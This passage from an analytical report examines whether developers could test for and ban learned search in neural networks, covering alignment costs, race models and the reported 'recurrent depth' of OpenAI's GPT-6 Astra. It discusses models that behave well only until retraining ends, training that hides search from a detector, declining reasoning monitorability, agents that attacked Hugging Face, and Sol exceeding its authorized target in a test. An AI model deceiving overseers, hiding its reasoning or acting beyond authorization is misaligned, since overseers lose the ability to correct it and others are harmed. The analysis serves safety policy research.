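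The usual tools can detect a concept that the network doesn't use or miss one that it does. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with it. Changing the network's activations is a better test, but it is hard to change one concept without disturbing many others. A negative result is even weaker evidence. If a simple probe finds no candidate moves, the network may be storing them in a form the probe can't read. Early work on the Sokoban network found good evidence of a plan but couldn't rule out a set of heuristics, even though that network has only 1.29 million weights, less than 1/100,000 as many as GPT-3.

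Competition makes an imperfect test for search less effective, because developers want to release the best-performing network that passes. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks, half of which search, and the test catches 80% of those that do and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It rejects 45 networks and passes 55, of which ten still search. If search helps as much as its defenders believe, the best performer of the 55 will probably be one of those ten, and its search will be of a kind the test can't detect. Training the network directly against the test would be worse, because gradient descent could then turn a search the test detects into one it misses.

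In that case, the ban might do little harm to competitiveness, since the released system would still search, but the remaining searches would be harder to study than the ones the ban removed. A broader test would miss fewer searches but reject more harmless networks. For example, an inspector could flag any network that represents the consequences of its actions. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this would catch every agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals, including agents that never compare two plans.

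## How large a cost can a developer bear?

Even with a reliable test for learned search, developers would obey a ban only if their businesses could survive it. That would depend on how much the ban set them back and on whether it made their systems weaker, more expensive or later to release.

### Performance, money and time

Leike's three alignment taxes are partly interchangeable. A developer can often recover lost performance by spending more on computing, or avoid spending more by waiting until computing gets cheaper. But the added cost depends heavily on whether the extra computing goes to training the system or running it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for customers over its lifetime. Doubling the training cost raises the total by 17%, while doubling the running cost raises it by 83%. A developer with many customers would therefore much rather pay for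 longer training than for longer reasoning.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, distinguishes two ways a safe method can compete with an unsafe one. It is resource-competitive if it costs about as much, and date-competitive if it becomes available at about the same time, even at a much higher price. Kokotajlo worries more about date-competitiveness. This seems right, because a government or a rich company can pay a higher price, but neither can use a safe method that hasn't been invented by the time the unsafe one is available.

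Developers already accept some costs for safety. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It didn't quantify either cost, so these examples don't show how large a cost a leading developer will accept.

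### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo's dilemma concerns safety schemes built on existing training methods. One such scheme trains a system to win debates before human judges, then has it debate questions people need answered. Kokotajlo conjectures that the leading systems will combine the best algorithms, the best training objectives, and the best environments or data, and that a system missing any of these will be much less competitive.

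A developer can train the system under the safety scheme from the start. This means replacing the best objectives and environments with those the scheme requires, and the developer will probably fall behind competitors. Alternatively, the developer can train the strongest possible system and retrain it afterwards. By then the system may be a learned optimizer with the wrong goal, and if it understands what the retraining is for, it may behave well only until the retraining ends. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive developers would have to create misaligned optimizers deliberately and then hope to align them.

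Under a ban on learned search, the developer has the same choice between restricting training throughout, for example by limiting depth, and trying to remove the search from a finished network. Removal happens only after training has produced the search that the ban was supposed to prevent. It also damages a network that relies on its search, as erasing the Sokoban network's plans did.

One commenter suggested training an agent together with a system that answers questions about what the agent knows, so that every update affects both and they improve together. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, would have become nearly as good if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The commenter thought so. A network that does both might need to be only slightly larger, since it would only report what it already knew, and training could probably find it in only slightly more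 time. This is a good argument for schemes that add an ability. It is less useful to a developer who wants to remove one, although a system that could truthfully report what its own search was doing might make a ban on learned optimization less necessary.

Another commenter argued that language alone contains enough structure to teach high-level thinking, especially if the first very advanced system's main job is to help build the next one, so the developer could avoid training agents in simulated worlds. John Maxwell, a third participant, doubted that learning to predict text would produce an agent at all. Kokotajlo accepted that the dilemma doesn't arise if the leading systems aren't agents, and has since written that pretrained language models mostly turned out not to be. But developers no longer stop at pretraining. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning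 to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, which is much closer to search than predicting the next word is.

Maxwell also distinguished between training that happens to produce an agent and training that benefits from one. If the agent is an accident, preventing it need not make the system worse. Training benefits from an agent only if avoiding it causes a significant loss, say more than 20% of performance, on top of the direct cost of the precautions. Maxwell thought most of Kokotajlo's examples were accidents. The same distinction applies to the evidence of planning inside language models.

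### Turning compute into months

To compare a technical loss with the distance between competitors, it helps to express both in months. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. If a restricted method needs m times as much training compute as an unrestricted one, a developer with a fixed amount of compute reaches any given level of performance about

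12 × log(m) / log(6)

months late. The conversion and the figures below are this report's own illustration. The last column assumes that the developer's compute also triples every year, so that the two kinds of progress together amount to a factor of 18.

| Source of the requirement | Compute needed | Delay from algorithms alone | Delay if compute also triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, 10 unrelated tasks | 1.0025 times | half a day | a third of a day |
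| Toy model, 100 unrelated tasks | 1.25 times | 1.5 months | 0.9 months |
| A method that needs twice the compute | 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Toy model, 1,000 unrelated tasks | 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| Hex, replacing a search of 64 positions | 34 times | 24 months | 15 months |

Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Counting only algorithmic progress, three months is equivalent to a factor of about 1.57 in training compute. A leading developer could therefore use a method that needs up to about 57% more training compute without falling behind the best unrestricted model available for download. If the method needed twice the compute, the developer would fall more than a month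 and a half behind that model.

The shorter delays in the last column don't reduce the competitor's advantage in effective compute at any given moment. Faster progress lets the restricted developer catch up to today's systems sooner, but it also moves competitors further ahead in each month of delay. A developer with enough money could avoid the delay by buying more chips, and the tax would then be the cost of those chips.

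The calculation also assumes that every new algorithm helps the restricted method as much as the unrestricted one. If the restricted method instead improved by a factor of only 2.45 a year (the square root of six), a twofold disadvantage would grow to almost fivefold after one year and twelvefold after two. A limit on depth could easily slow progress in this way, because it rules out any improvement that works by adding depth.

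Some abilities may be out of reach however long a model trains. Longer training can't make up for missing depth, so under a limit on depth the model would have to write out its longer calculations. The extra computation would then happen during use rather than training, and the conversion doesn't cover it.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety teams would choose when competing to build a powerful AI system. Each of the n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels a unit of capability. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures how much the teams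 mind losing to one another.

Suppose two teams both know who is ahead and by how much. If the leader is too careful, the other team will cut its own safety and overtake. The most safety the leader can choose without provoking this is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the size of the lead and e is how much the teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance falls to 40%.

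When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again capped at 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With the same values, two teams that can see each other's capability face a higher average chance of 67%. Close races are then especially dangerous because both teams know they are close.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how competitors would divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single competitor could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low. Among evenly matched competitors, making compute more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

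Both models suggest that a developer with a comfortable lead can bear a larger cost than one in a close race. They probably overstate the pressure in ordinary commerce, where several companies can make money at the same time and a company that is behind this year may be ahead next year. They may also understate it, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know exactly how dangerous their choices are, while a developer who thinks learned search is harmless has no reason to bear any cost to avoid it.

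### OpenAI and recurrent depth

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for the looped transformer, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but reduces its need to write down its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) adds that many businesses were complaining about the price of the leading models at the time.

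News accounts of OpenAI's response differ. Kahn treats the looping as fact, and reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Hashim writes only that Pachocki didn't deny it. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputed the story, denied that Astra's thinking takes place in a hidden layer, and described the reduction in written reasoning as unintentional. Pachocki gave one figure, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details of the architecture later.

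Doubling a network's depth could still matter. In Vendrov's imaginary network, going from 50 steps to 100 would allow ten successive batches of candidates instead of five. Greater depth allows a longer learned search, but it doesn't prove that Astra has learned to search. OpenAI's published tests measure how much Astra can do without writing and don't identify the procedure it uses.

Critics objected mostly to the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The Information had also reported that the major laboratories were all discussing such techniques and that Anthropic and Google might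 well adopt them, according to Dong Jing's *OpenAI's New Model "Astra"* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Defenders replied that Astra would have become harder to monitor anyway. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) blames several developments other than looping: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models rather than changes in architecture, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026).

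Sebastian Raschka similarly argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, needs 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. This is a fair warning against treating short reasoning as hidden reasoning, but readers still lose information when the text is missing.

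The best available measurement is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. It found that without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Doubling the depth doesn't obviously explain a more than eightfold difference, but the effect of extra depth needn't be proportional, and Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, not Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. How much Astra can do without writing is a separate question, and OpenAI's November study linked that ability to both pretraining and some changes in architecture.

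Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much performance it would have lost by leaving looping out. Some researchers expected Astra's gains in coding and computer use to rival the leap to GPT-4, according to Dong's account of the original story. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalization, while Sol scored 7.8%. On an independent index of coding tasks, however, Raschka found Astra at the frontier but not far ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (2026) credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together and gives no separate figure for architecture. If looping contributed little, OpenAI could have left it out without losing much performance, but a large contribution would give competitors a strong reason to copy it.

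Dong also reports that OpenAI was reducing the number of loops to keep the written reasoning visible. If so, OpenAI accepted some loss of performance for safety, but not the larger loss from avoiding loops altogether. The race models predict roughly this for a developer with a modest lead, though a single case is weak evidence for those models.

### What would make a cost bearable

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety, but only if the developer is willing to let competitors come closer. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others. A developer who accepts that argument may see a lead as protection and be reluctant to give it up.

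Shared rules would make a bigger difference. If every developer had to use a method that needs twice the compute, each new ability would reach the public about 4.6 months later, but no developer would fall behind another. Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2019 that even very uncompetitive safety schemes could be useful if campaigners stopped others from building or deploying unsafe systems, though he expected that to be hard. Pachocki now wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and calls for governments to make international coordination a top priority.

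The rule would have to cover nearly everyone near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind, so a rule that bound only American companies and doubled their compute requirements would put a Chinese developer ahead, unless China adopted it too. Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance. They can't yet test reliably for learned search, but they could use Redwood Research's measure of depth. Publishing that measure for Astra would have replaced the conflicting reports with a number. It might also discourage competitors from copying a technique because of a rumour, which is close to what Pachocki feared when he warned of a race into unmonitorability.

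*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under the EU's code of practice, such reports already go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Reporting alone doesn't limit how far monitoring can deteriorate. OpenAI has promised not to let it deteriorate beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but as Gizmodo points out, it hasn't defined the limit. A competitor deciding whether to show similar restraint therefore can't tell what OpenAI has committed to.

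Liability could make a safer method cheaper than an unsafe one. If the method costs an extra $200 million a year, it pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion judgment by two percentage points. This works only if courts can establish what went wrong and the company can afford to pay. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Liability might therefore do more to discourage hidden reasoning if the law treated missing records as evidence against the developer. If a disaster caused more damage than the company's entire value, even a certain judgment would be too small a deterrent.

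Buyers may also pay for safety they can observe. OpenAI advertises Astra as its most aligned model, and reports that it never went beyond its authorized target in a test where Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Customers can understand this difference, because an agent that attacks the wrong computer is expensive for them, but they can't see whether a network compares plans internally. A bank might pay extra for a system whose decisions its auditors can follow, but a network with millions of stored responses isn't necessarily easier to follow than one that searches.
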